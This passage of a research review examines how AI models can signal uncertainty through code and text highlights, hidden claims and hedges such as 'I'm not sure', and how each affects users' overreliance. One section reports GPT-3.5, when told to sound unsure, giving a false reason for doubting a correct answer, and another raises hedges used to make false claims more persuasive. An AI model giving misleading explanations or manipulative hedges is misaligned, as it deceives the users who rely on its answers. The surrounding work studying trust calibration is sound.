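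Many participants wanted the assistant to explain why it was unsure, mainly so that they could work out what was wrong. Some suggested a slider or buttons for adjusting the threshold. Participants were less keen on highlights that updated as the user typed. They were also less keen on lists of alternatives for single tokens, because correcting a token by hand was quicker, but they would have welcomed alternatives for whole lines or blocks. When the model was very unsure, they preferred no suggestion at all.

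These are reactions to mock-ups, and people may like a display that does not help them. Participants' ranking of the three tools also seemed to depend more on the quality of the Codex completion than on the highlights. One participant ranked the generation-probability tool first and the edit-model tool last because the generation-probability tool had come with working Python.

### Adding alternatives and explanations

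*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that adds explanations and alternatives to highlights and changes which tokens are highlighted. At each step, the assistant considers the other tokens the model might have written and generates a short preview of the code that would follow each one. A second model scores how much each alternative would change what the program does. The assistant combines these scores with the model's uncertainty, so it highlights a choice between two methods of protecting passwords but not a choice between variable names. Selecting a highlight opens the list of alternatives, each with a short explanation.

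Eighteen people, sixteen of them students, did programming tasks that tend to lead to insecure code. Each person did two tasks with HiLDe and two with a plain assistant that used the same model and offered up to five complete alternatives. The researchers did not tell participants to focus on security.

The finished code contained 2.67 vulnerabilities on average with HiLDe and 3.89 with the plain assistant, a drop of 31% (p = 0.01). Participants made 42 deliberate security repairs, 71% of them with HiLDe. They took longer to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, 76 seconds on average compared with 36. A vulnerability left in the finished code is an error that the programmer accepted, so the vulnerability count comes closer to measuring overreliance than any result in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

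HiLDe differed from the plain assistant in its highlights, explanations and suggested alternatives, and no group saw highlights alone, so the study does not show that the highlights caused the improvement. The alternatives may have mattered a great deal. The plain assistant only ever suggested one weak method of protecting passwords, and every solution written with it protected them badly. HiLDe listed stronger methods that its users could choose.

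One task repeated the problem seen in Base 7. Participants had to check that a file was inside a permitted folder. With HiLDe, they often replaced the marked code with `os.path.abspath`, a better option that stops an attacker from using a path that climbs out of the folder. It does not stop one who uses a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. None of them chose `os.path.realpath`, which handles both. The resulting vulnerability was the only one more common with HiLDe than with the plain assistant.

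The study provides little evidence about distrust. Participants were equally confident in their solutions with either assistant. Anaya González and colleagues report that trust in AI-generated code was significantly higher with HiLDe, but the averages they print are lower for HiLDe (3.39) than for the plain assistant (3.72). All the tasks were prone to insecure code, so the study also cannot show whether HiLDe would make people reject code that was already fine.

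### Marking files and whole changes

Coding agents now change many files at once, and highlighting individual tokens does not scale well to that much code. If an agent writes 2,000 lines of about ten tokens each and the assistant highlights one token in twenty, the reviewer has 1,000 highlights to check. The reviewer first needs to know which files deserve attention.

For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with 17 practitioners in a project between Lund University and the software company JetBrains. The practitioners complained that agents present all their code with the same confidence, so a reviewer has to read every line with equal care. They sketched a tool that shows an overview of the change, then single files, then small groups of related edits.

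The sketches contain two kinds of mark. The first shows a risk level for each file and line, which is higher for code that the project has rarely changed. It marks where a mistake might do more damage or deserve more care, and it would look the same whether or not the agent's code was right, so it is not strictly a low-confidence cue. The second comes from another language model, which checks the change and gives parts of it a red, yellow or green light. A red light works much like a low-confidence cue. The model that assigns the lights can be wrong too, and Heander and colleagues want the display to make clear that its verdicts are only probable. A mistaken green light could do more harm than a missing highlight, because it signals that the code is probably correct.

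The researchers then showed an animated prototype to 43 practitioners. 67% agreed that the tool would help them judge whether generated code was trustworthy, and 63% that it would help them make better decisions about merging (adding a change to the shared code). About a third had taken part in the earlier workshops, so they may have been inclined to like it. More importantly, nobody reviewed any code with the tool, so their answers reflect only what they expected from such marks. In the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, even good marks left some participants unsure what to do.

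Reviewers may also react more strongly to doubt about an agent's code than to doubt about a colleague's. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for a reviewer's approval. If doubts remained about a change, 19.4% said they would block it if a human had written it, and 43.9% if an AI had. Rahman and colleagues recommend that tools make unresolved uncertainty visible. Their results suggest that this could block some sound changes as well as faulty ones, although people may act differently in a real review than they say they would in a survey. Highlighting also cannot help when nobody reviews the code, and Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review.

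None of these 2025 and 2026 studies measures how often programmers accept faulty code with and without uncertainty marks. HiLDe comes closest, but its design cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the assistant's other features. Such an experiment is feasible. Rahman and colleagues describe a similar one by Singh and colleagues (2026), in which 385 developers decided whether to accept correct and incorrect code revisions. Labels saying that a human or an AI had written the revision had no statistically supported effect, while more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. Replacing the authorship labels with uncertainty marks would show how many incorrect revisions the marks help developers catch and how many correct ones they cause developers to reject.

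## Highlighting uncertain words and claims in written answers

Highlights in written answers only help readers who are willing and able to check them, which usually means looking for the facts elsewhere, whereas a programmer can run a highlighted line of code. Experiments on highlights in written answers have had mixed results. In one, red shading on uncertain words led people to accept more of the assistant's answers. In another, red marks on uncertain numbers more than doubled the share of people who chose correctly when the assistant had made a mistake. The two designs differ in which part of the answer they mark and in how they mark it.

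### Which part to mark

Highlighting single words can show the exact date or dose in doubt, but highlights based on generation probability will often mark harmless phrasing as well. Readers can check a whole claim, such as whether the FDA approved a drug, more easily than a single word such as "approved". To highlight claims, the system has to split the answer into pieces and score each one. If the answer argues for a conclusion, the pieces can be steps in the reasoning. Scoring the pieces separately can miss errors in how they connect.

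Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 12 daily users of language models to read long answers and highlight whatever they doubted. The readers marked words, sentences and whole passages, and also pairs of statements that seemed to conflict. One asked why an answer said something was observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. To check a precise detail, such as a name or date, most planned to search the web. For a vague statement, they were more likely to ask the model to explain. When they doubted a whole passage, they rarely checked it claim by claim, and some would abandon it.

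A single score for the whole answer is quick to read and suits a yes-or-no decision. The programmers in the code study disliked it because it does not show where in the answer the problem is.

### How to mark it

A heat map shades text more darkly where the system is less certain, but readers have to decide for themselves how dark a shade should worry them. With one or two colours, the designer sets that threshold. In pilot tests for *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that schemes with more than two colours were less effective than those with one or two.

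A second colour for confident text can mislead readers when the system assigns high confidence to a false claim. A display that only marks uncertain text in red leaves the claim unmarked, while a display that also uses green marks it green.

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, compared six ways of showing a factuality score, which estimates how likely a part of the answer is to be true. Online survey participants preferred the design that coloured every phrase by its score, and they trusted the model more with it than with unmarked text. The researchers also tested two ways of linking the answer to its sources, reference numbers and graded highlights. Both raised trust, but neither made it easier to judge whether the answer was accurate. Participants were rating imagined use, and a cue that raises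 trust is useful only if people place the extra trust in correct answers.

A designer can also hide the doubtful part. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) gives the example of a biography which states that a man studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950. If the system has low confidence in the claim about the move, it can replace the claim with "[..]" or with a vaguer one, such as that he moved "to another country in the 1950s". The vaguer version gives readers no cue that the system's confidence was low.

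### Three levels compared on medical questions

Villavicencio and colleagues compared highlights on words, reasoning steps and whole answers. They recruited 275 US residents through the recruitment site Prolific and kept 192 after screening and attention checks. Almost all had a university degree, and the researchers excluded people with medical jobs. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people would find hard. For each question, everyone read the same text, an answer GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow the links under the answer or use a search panel on the page before deciding.

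The researchers put 48 people in each of four groups:

- **Word level:** red shading on each word, based on generation probability.
- **Step level:** a diagram in which lines connect the main claim to arguments for and against it. Each part showed an uncertainty percentage that came from the model's stated confidence, adjusted with a published calibration method.
- **Whole answer:** a red bar and one uncertainty percentage, also from stated confidence.
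- **No cue:** the plain answer.

| | No cue | Word level | Step level | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 67.4% | 73.0%* | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Right answers accepted | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Questions where people clicked a link | 55.7% | No significant change | 31.8%* | No significant change |
| Questions where people searched the web | 34.2% | No significant change | 24.7%* | No significant change |
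| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96* | 4.09* |
| Accuracy of final answers | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with no cue. The figures come from the paper's text, which differs in places from its table by answer correctness. The text puts acceptance of wrong answers at 51.7% with no cue and 57.3% with word-level marks, while the table gives 47.2% and 58.3%. On the text's figures, the marks raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by almost the same amount, 5.9 and 5.6 points. On the table's figures, they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by only 6. A similar rise for both is the safer reading, because the researchers found no significant sign that the effect of any display depended on whether the answer was right.

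A low-confidence cue is meant to make users rely less on wrong answers, but the marks made them rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Because half the answers were wrong, the drop in underreliance and the rise in overreliance cancelled out, and accuracy stayed the same. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the same shifts would raise users' accuracy by almost five points. A designer who tracked only accuracy would then think the marks had worked, even though users would accept 57 of every 100 wrong answers, up from 52.

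People in the step-level group clicked links and searched less, but they did not accept more answers. The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain because the group's reported rates, 11.8% on questions with a right answer and 20.4% on questions with a wrong one, cannot average to its reported overall rate of 31.8%. The direction is more certain, since web searches fell too and people reported relying on the assistant's answer more often (74.3% of the time, compared with 67.5%).

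The whole-answer score made people slightly less confident in their own answers and changed nothing else significantly. None of the displays affected how long people took, how confident they were in the assistant's answers or how they rated it at the end, so the study gives no sign of blanket distrust. The whole-answer group accepted fewer right answers than the group with no cue, though, which is a reason to look for underreliance in a larger study.

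### Do the researchers' explanations hold up?

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people. Most words in a heat map are pale or unmarked, and readers may take them as confirmed, as some programmers did with unmarked code. This is plausible, but the study did not test how people interpreted the unmarked words. Some participants called the marks an "attention guide" and others called them "visual noise". One said that a lot of red words made them want to double-check.

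Another possible explanation is that the red fell mostly on harmless wording, so people who inspected the red words found nothing wrong and concluded that the answer was sound. The rise in acceptance is also modest evidence, because the confidence intervals of the two groups overlap (62.6% to 72.2% and 68.2% to 77.8%) and the researchers compared three displays with the plain answer, which makes a chance result more likely.

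The researchers suggest that people who saw the step-level display used its diagram as a substitute for outside checking. Twelve people in that group reported that they did not verify answers, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word-level group. One explained that the tool seemed "to summarize all key information", a comment that doesn't mention uncertainty. The diagram showed arguments as well as percentages, so it also served as an explanation, and the researchers cite earlier studies in which explanations increased overreliance. No group saw the diagram without the percentages, so either part could have caused the drop in checking.

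The paper also reports that the diagram made people more confident in the assistant, but its analyses conflict on this. In the main analysis, the step-level group was slightly less confident in the assistant's answers than the group with no cue (3.44 versus 3.58 out of 5). In an exploratory analysis, it was more confident (3.52 versus 3.24).

Losing these checks may not have done any harm. The step-level group accepted wrong answers as often as the group with no cue, which suggests that the no-cue group's extra link clicks and searches caught few errors. Some links were broken or irrelevant. One participant who reported "carefully verifying information through web search" got only half the questions right. An evaluator who counts link clicks as evidence of success could therefore be counting checks that don't work. The step-level group also did not finish faster.

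The researchers attribute the lack of any gain in accuracy to hard questions and overconfident estimates. The whole-answer scores cast some doubt on the second reason. Two of the four wrong answers had middling uncertainties, but one about which use of the drug dupilumab the FDA approved first had 87%, and one comparing two allergy medicines had 75%. If an answer to a yes-or-no question is 87% likely to be wrong, there is good reason to give the opposite answer. Yet the group that saw these numbers accepted wrong answers at least as often as the group that did not. Participants may not have known how to interpret the percentage, and one wrote that they "did not understand how the certainty was determined".

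A larger problem is that the three displays differ in more than the part of the answer they mark. The word-level group saw generation probabilities as a heat map, the step-level group saw adjusted stated confidence in a diagram, and the whole-answer group saw stated confidence as a bar. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level calls for its own method, and that using one method for all three would produce unrealistic displays. That is a fair defence if the aim is to compare designs that a company might ship, but it means we cannot tell from the study whether marking words rather than steps caused the higher acceptance. A cleaner test could shade words, sentences or the whole answer in the same red, with scores from one confidence measure.

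### Coloured numbers in product search

In Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment on choosing a car, 90 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined that they ran a delivery service. For each of five pairs of sport utility vehicles, they had to pick the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

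People with the language model took about half as long as those with the search engine, 1.6 minutes per choice compared with 3.4. On the first four pairs the two groups were similarly accurate, at 95% and 92%. The researchers had chosen the fifth pair because the model tended to give the wrong cargo space for one of the cars, the Toyota 4Runner, by reporting the figure with the rear seats up. On that pair, 93% of the people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the language model. Thirty of the 51 people using the model asked it only one question, and 23 of those got a wrong answer and followed it without noticing the error. The group using the model rated its results as reliable as the other group rated the search engine's.

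The second experiment added highlights and split 120 workers into three groups, which all used the same language model tool to make three choices. One group saw plain answers. Another saw red highlights on measurements that the model had given a generation probability of 50% or less. The third saw the same red highlights, plus green ones on the remaining measurements. The highlights covered only measurements, such as length and cargo space. For a value like 47.2, the system used the probability of the "47" and ignored the decimal part.

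All three groups did well on the first two choices, which were easy. On the third, where the first answer often contained errors, 26% of people who saw plain answers chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw red and green. Both highlighted versions did significantly better than plain text.

The logs show that this happened because highlights led people to check much more often when checking was needed. Among people who opened with one question that asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a meaningful follow-up on the third choice, compared with 2 of 19 without them. The highlights also caused some needless checking, since 5 of 24 people who had them asked again on the second choice, where the answer was right. On the third choice, about half of the people with highlights in this group still did not check.

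Highlighting may have slightly lowered trust in the tool. People with plain answers rated its reliability 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for red highlights and 4.0 for red and green. They rated their search experience 4.2, compared with 3.9 and 3.7. None of these differences was significant, although two came close (p = 0.06). The easy choices mostly produced correct, high-confidence answers, so the experiment does not show how people would react to frequent red marks on correct numbers. Bo, Wan and Anderson studied whether highlights lead people to reject correct answers.

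### Why the two experiments disagree

The medical study and the second car experiment both used red marks based on generation probability, so that signal alone cannot explain why their results differed.

In the car task, the highlights marked a few measurements that the choice depended on. In the medical task, shading could appear on any word, including words irrelevant to the yes-or-no decision.

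Spatharioti and colleagues arranged for the highlights to match the model's errors closely. They gave the model the true measurements in hidden instructions for every query except the first one on the third choice. Its answers were therefore mostly right and confident until that point, and then often wrong and unsure. Villavicencio and colleagues did not arrange such a match and used the model's probabilities unaltered. The car experiment shows how people respond to highlights that coincide with errors, but it gives little evidence of how often generation probability would produce such highlights. The seats-up error from the first experiment is a real measurement of the right car, so a model might well report it with high probability. Nobody could check this because GPT-3.5 did not return token probabilities.

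The hidden instructions also made the tool give the correct measurements when participants asked again, so one more question was usually enough to check. Checking was harder for medical participants, who had to find a suitable page and understand it, and some who tried still got the answer wrong.

**How wary people already were.** In the medical study, people who saw no cue rejected almost half of the wrong answers and clicked a link on more than half of the questions. Villavicencio and colleagues think this scepticism left less room for a cue to help. On the hard car choice, about three quarters of the people with plain answers chose wrongly.

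The code study supports the explanation that highlights help when they track errors, because only the highlights that closely matched errors improved results. In the car experiment, the logs show that people improved by asking again, which supports the explanation that highlights help when answers are easy to check. An experiment could test which explanation is right by repeating the car task with a tool that gives the same wrong number the second time, as a real assistant might. If the benefit disappeared, designers would need to pair highlights with a check that doesn't rely on the model.

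### Hiding the doubtful part

Do and Geyer avoided the problem of a poor signal by using human judgements of which claims were false. They recruited 148 employees of their own company, IBM, in 22 countries. Each participant read four short biographies that ChatGPT had written about people they had almost certainly not heard of. The biographies averaged 34 factual claims each, and 43% of the claims were false. Each biography linked to its subject's Wikipedia page, which participants could treat as correct. After each biography, they judged whether one claim from the original text was true.

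| Version of the biography | Claims judged correctly | Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | Opened the Wikipedia link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| False claims highlighted in orange | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| True claims highlighted in blue | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| False claims removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| False claims made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

Removing false claims or making them vague led to significantly better judgements than highlighting them in orange. Neither change was significantly better than leaving the text unmarked, but people trusted the assistant more with either one than with any other version. People who saw vague claims also accepted fewer false statements than people who saw orange highlights.

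The orange result is surprising because the highlights were perfectly accurate, so anyone who rejected every orange claim and accepted the rest would have made no mistakes. Instead, this group had the lowest score, although its gap from the group with no marks was not significant. They also opened Wikipedia least often, perhaps because some of them relied on the highlights instead of checking, but that difference was not significant either. With more than two fifths of the claims marked, a biography may also have looked too unreliable to read closely. The result is at least a warning that even perfectly accurate highlights may not help readers.

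The comparison favours hiding in two ways. After the system removes a false claim, a participant who meets that claim in the question can reject it simply because it is missing from the biography. The signal also never hid a true claim. A deployed signal would hide some true claims and miss some false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, removal at the strict threshold in the earlier invented example would hide 90 true ones and leave 40 false ones, with nothing in the text marked as doubtful. With highlighting, a reader can at least check a claim that is wrongly marked.

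Readers also rated the answers about equally complete in all five versions, but they knew nothing about the people described and could hardly notice what was missing. Do and Geyer suggest letting readers reveal the hidden text by pointing at it. They say that their results do not apply to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight, and that vague statements may be unsuitable where precision matters, as in medicine.

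They also report that some programmers in the code study could not see why an assistant would highlight its own mistakes and thought it should not show them at all. A system that is nearly certain a claim is false could reasonably leave it out. Highlights make more sense for claims that might be true, which make up most of what real uncertainty signals flag.

### Ranking the claims in a long answer

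Readers often have no time to check every mark in a long answer, so U-Lens, a tool by Mei and colleagues, lists the marks in a panel in order of priority. It highlights words, sentences and passages that may be wrong, as well as statements that may conflict. Selecting an item in the panel opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search or a follow-up question.

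Mei and colleagues trained the score on 7,059 pieces of text from 150 answers, each labelled as supported or not by a stronger model with web search. At run time the score uses signals from the generation process, so the tool needs a model that gives access to them. Mei and colleagues used the openly available Qwen3-8B.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used U-Lens for one long answer and a simpler display for another. The simpler display labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support, using scores from the same trained predictor as U-Lens. Participants imagined they were preparing background material for a teammate, and they could check only five items per answer.

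| Average per person | Sentence labels | U-Lens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes | Significant |
| Checks spent on text with no error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 | Significant |
| Items checked and judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% | Not significant |
| Quality of the final note (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 | Significant |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 | Significant |

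With sentence labels, about a third of the checks went to text that was correct, compared with almost none with U-Lens. Both displays used the same predictor, so this large difference suggests that ranking and explaining marks can matter as much as the signal behind them. But U-Lens changed the part of the text it marked, the ranking, the explanations and the suggested actions together, so the effect of each is unknown. The study also had no group with plain text, so it doesn't show whether either display works better than no cue. People took U-Lens's main suggested action in 43 of 90 checks, so they did not follow it blindly.

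The gain in finding errors did not clearly carry over to judging them, because the ten-point difference in correct judgements could be due to chance with so few participants. Similarly, people in the medical study who looked for evidence often still reached the wrong answer.

Many participants liked that U-Lens marked details they would otherwise have taken for granted, such as a birthplace. Eight of the 18 thought the cards had too much text or were repetitive, and one wanted to see only the reason a claim was uncertain. One participant said sentence labels could be enough for simple facts such as dates.

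Six participants worried that jumping between marked claims gave them a fragmented view of the answer, or that they might miss problems elsewhere. One admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Another spent extra effort on the unmarked parts in case the tool had left out something important. The results cover only the five items that each person checked, so they do not show how many errors in unchecked text people passed on to their imagined teammate. A product test could count these by asking experts to mark every error in the finished document.

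## Wording a hedge such as "I'm not sure"

A hedge is part of the sentence that gives the answer, so it is harder to skip over than a red highlight. An assistant can also use it in a voice conversation because it needs no special display. The designer has to decide whether to word the doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure") or impersonally ("it's unclear"), how strongly to express it, and which answers to hedge.

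### First-person and impersonal hedges

In September 2023, Kim and colleagues compared "I'm not sure" with "it's unclear" in a preregistered experiment. Of the 404 participants they kept, 104 saw answers without hedges, 92 saw first-person hedges, 94 saw impersonal hedges and 114 had no assistant. The first-person hedges began with "I'm not sure" or "I'm not certain" and continued with a phrase such as "but it seems to me" or "but I'd guess that". The impersonal hedges began with "It's unclear", "It's not clear" or "There is uncertainty" and continued with "but it seems like".

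| Average | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Accuracy of final answers | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the assistant's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | n/a |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Questions where people reported searching the web | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9%* |
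| Wish to use the assistant (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | n/a |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57* |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with no hedges. For people without an assistant, "accepted" means they reached the assistant's answer without seeing it.

First-person hedges lowered acceptance by about six points and raised accuracy by about nine. Impersonal hedges also lowered acceptance and raised accuracy, but by roughly half as much, and neither change was significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective of a hedge matters, and later work has repeated this as an established result. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment as showing that people rely less on answers whose hedges contain personal pronouns than on answers whose hedges do not.

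Kim and colleagues directly compared the groups that saw first-person and impersonal hedges, and the only significant difference was in how much people wanted to use the assistant. The two kinds of hedge may work equally well for acceptance and accuracy. The wordings also differed in more than the pronoun. Some first-person hedges, but no impersonal ones, contained the word "guess", which sounds less reliable than "seems". A test of the pronoun alone would compare "I'm not sure, but it seems like" with "It's not certain, but it seems like".

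### Which answers people stopped accepting

The researchers then looked separately at the four questions the assistant got right and the four it got wrong. They had not planned this analysis and treat it as exploratory. On the questions the assistant got wrong, people who saw plain answers were correct 33.0% of the time, compared with 47.8% for those who saw first-person hedges, 40.1% for those who saw impersonal hedges and 64.7% for those without an assistant.

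Because the questions were yes-or-no, acceptance can be calculated directly from these figures. The table also separates answers with a hedge from those without one.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **No hedges** | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| **First-person group, all answers** | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.9% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
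| **Impersonal group, all answers** | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| **No assistant (same answer reached unaided)** | 77.9% | 35.3% |

Overreliance fell in both hedged groups, and underreliance did not rise in either. But within the impersonal group, a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 points and of right answers by about 12. The drop for right answers does not show in the group's overall acceptance of right answers because its members accepted unhedged ones more often than the group with no hedges did (94.8% compared with 88.5%).

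One explanation is that readers who see some hedges take an unhedged answer as a sign of confidence. A participant in the first-person group described doing this: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." If this explanation is right, people should also have accepted more of the unhedged wrong answers, but the impersonal group accepted them about as often as people who saw no hedges.

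The first-person group, by contrast, accepted fewer wrong answers even when those answers carried no hedge, 56.4% compared with 67.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. They did not become warier of right answers, so they were not simply distrusting everything. They may have checked more carefully throughout, although their web searches did not rise significantly. The gap could also be chance, since these figures compare different people on four questions each and the researchers give no significance tests for them.

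### Random hedges on an assistant that is wrong half the time

The hedges appeared at random, so they gave people no information about which answers were wrong. Reversing every hedged answer would have introduced as many errors as it corrected. The gain in accuracy must therefore have come from something else people knew or found out.

In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web on 34.1% of the questions with a hedge and 23.0% of those without. They reported basing their final answer on the assistant's answer 57.4% of the time when it had a hedge and 73.2% of the time when it did not. In the impersonal group, people spent about 23 seconds longer on a question when the answer had a hedge. Eleven participants wrote that the assistant's uncertainty had led them to check its links, and 13 wrote that it had led them to search for themselves.

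In this experiment, almost everyone without an assistant searched, and that group was the most accurate and the fastest. The assistant was wrong on half the questions by design, so nearly any other source was an improvement. Hedges brought people close to the accuracy they would have had with no assistant, but it is hard to tell from this how hedges would affect people whose assistant is more accurate than their own searching.

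With an assistant this inaccurate, users also lose little by trusting it less. If hedges lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points, accuracy would not change here, but it would fall with an assistant that is usually right.

Random placement, by contrast, probably understates what hedges can do, and the table gives a rough idea of how much. People in the impersonal group were correct on 94.8% of unhedged right answers and 48.0% of hedged wrong ones, so they would have averaged 71% if hedges had appeared on all of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. The same calculation gives 65% for the random hedges they actually saw. For first-person hedges, the figures are 72% and 69%. The real benefit might be larger, because people who noticed that hedges always meant an error would probably learn to act on them.

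Even so, people accepted about half of the hedged wrong answers. A designer who adds accurate hedges should expect many people to read "I'm not sure, but it seems like the FDA has approved it" and answer "yes".

### How participants explained the hedges

At the end, Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people in the hedged groups when and why they thought the assistant expressed uncertainty. Most (102) said that the assistant could not answer that particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting or unreliable information. Ten thought the question was hard, and five took the hedge as encouragement to check. All of these interpretations give a person some reason to verify the answer.

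A few people thought the assistant hedged to seem more human, to avoid liability, or because its makers had restricted what it could say about medicine. Someone who believes a hedge is legal boilerplate will treat it like a static disclaimer, even if the system shows it only when confidence is low. Adding a short, true reason to the hedge might prevent this, such as "I found two sources that disagree, so I'm not sure."

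The two wordings also led people to explain the uncertainty differently. In the first-person group, 20.7% put it down to the assistant's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% compared with 41.3%). "I'm not sure" makes the uncertainty sound like a weakness in the assistant rather than a fact about medicine, which might explain why only first-person hedges reduced people's wish to use the assistant, from 3.25 to 2.91 on the five-point scale.

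Beliefs about the assistant's trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the groups (3.90 with no hedges, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones). Ratings of how human it seemed did not differ significantly either, although the researchers had expected first-person hedges to raise them. The study's main warning about answer abandonment is that hedges reduced people's wish to use the assistant. However, every second answer was hedged, far more than a well-chosen threshold would produce for a good assistant. The drop may be smaller when hedges are rare, or larger after weeks of use, and a single 20-minute session cannot settle either point.

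### Degrees of doubt

An assistant can also express doubt in degrees, from "I'm somewhat sure" down to "I'm not sure". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how people interpret these phrases. They gave 301 US residents 40 questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or GPT-4o mini, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right.

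The first 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' token probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information that readers did not get from the text.

For the other 179 participants, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations with low, medium or high confidence, whatever the actual probability. People gave the lowest estimates to "I am not sure" answers, higher ones to "I am somewhat sure" and the highest to "I am sure". The evidence for each increase was very strong, and the pattern held for all three models. Ordinary readers therefore understand at least three levels of confidence expressed in words.

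People also had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least in answers with no explanation, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. So a hedge may do less to lower people's confidence when a hundred words of fluent explanation follow it.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant whose wording matched the model's probability. Their rule assigned low-confidence wording to probabilities below one cut-off, high-confidence wording to those above a second, higher cut-off, and medium wording to those in between. They kept only the estimates from cases where the wording a participant had seen happened to match this rule. These estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy, and separated right answers from wrong ones better, than those of people who had seen ordinary explanations. No participant used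 an assistant that followed the rule throughout, so the simulation leaves out anything people would learn from a series of well-matched hedges.

When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants were better at judging the assistant, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They picked the assistant's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the assistant's answer was right 39% of the time. They knew little about the subjects and were told to work from their own knowledge and the assistant's response.

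This result fits with that of Kim and colleagues, whose participants could search the web and became more accurate. In both studies hedges made people doubt the assistant, but doubt only helped those who could look up the answer elsewhere. The difference in question format may also have contributed, since rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, whereas rejecting one of four options leaves three.

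Telling a model to sound unsure can also make it give a false reason for doubting a correct answer. One question used by Steyvers and colleagues asks what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the right answer is their velocity. When told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Kim and colleagues avoided this by changing only the opening words. A designer can do the same by having the system insert a fixed phrase when the signal passes the threshold and leave the rest of the answer unchanged.

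In 2025, Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from an assistant that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Participants who saw medium uncertainty trusted the assistant more, were more satisfied and performed better than the others, whether or not the assistant was accurate. The researchers recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty, but say that accuracy should come first, especially on difficult tasks.

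If an assistant expresses medium doubt in every answer, the hedge doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The rise in trust is also not always desirable, since it occurred even when the assistant was often wrong. Kim and colleagues also worry that someone could add hedges to false statements to make them more persuasive. Marketing research by Oba and Berger supports this concern. It found that some hedges persuade better than others, with first-person phrases such as "I feel like" among the more persuasive.

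These two experiments are sometimes cited for more than they found. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites both when stating that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy. The hedges in the medical experiment were random, and therefore unreliable, and the first-person ones made people less willing to use the assistant. In the word game, medium uncertainty did best regardless of accuracy, which does not show that people benefit when the wording tracks accuracy.

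### The same phrase in different assistants

People interpret a hedge partly by comparing it with how the assistant usually talks. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured this with a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. An assistant called Marvin began an answer with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's", and participants chose either to rely on it or to look up the answer later. In the first version of the game, they saw only the phrase and never the answer.

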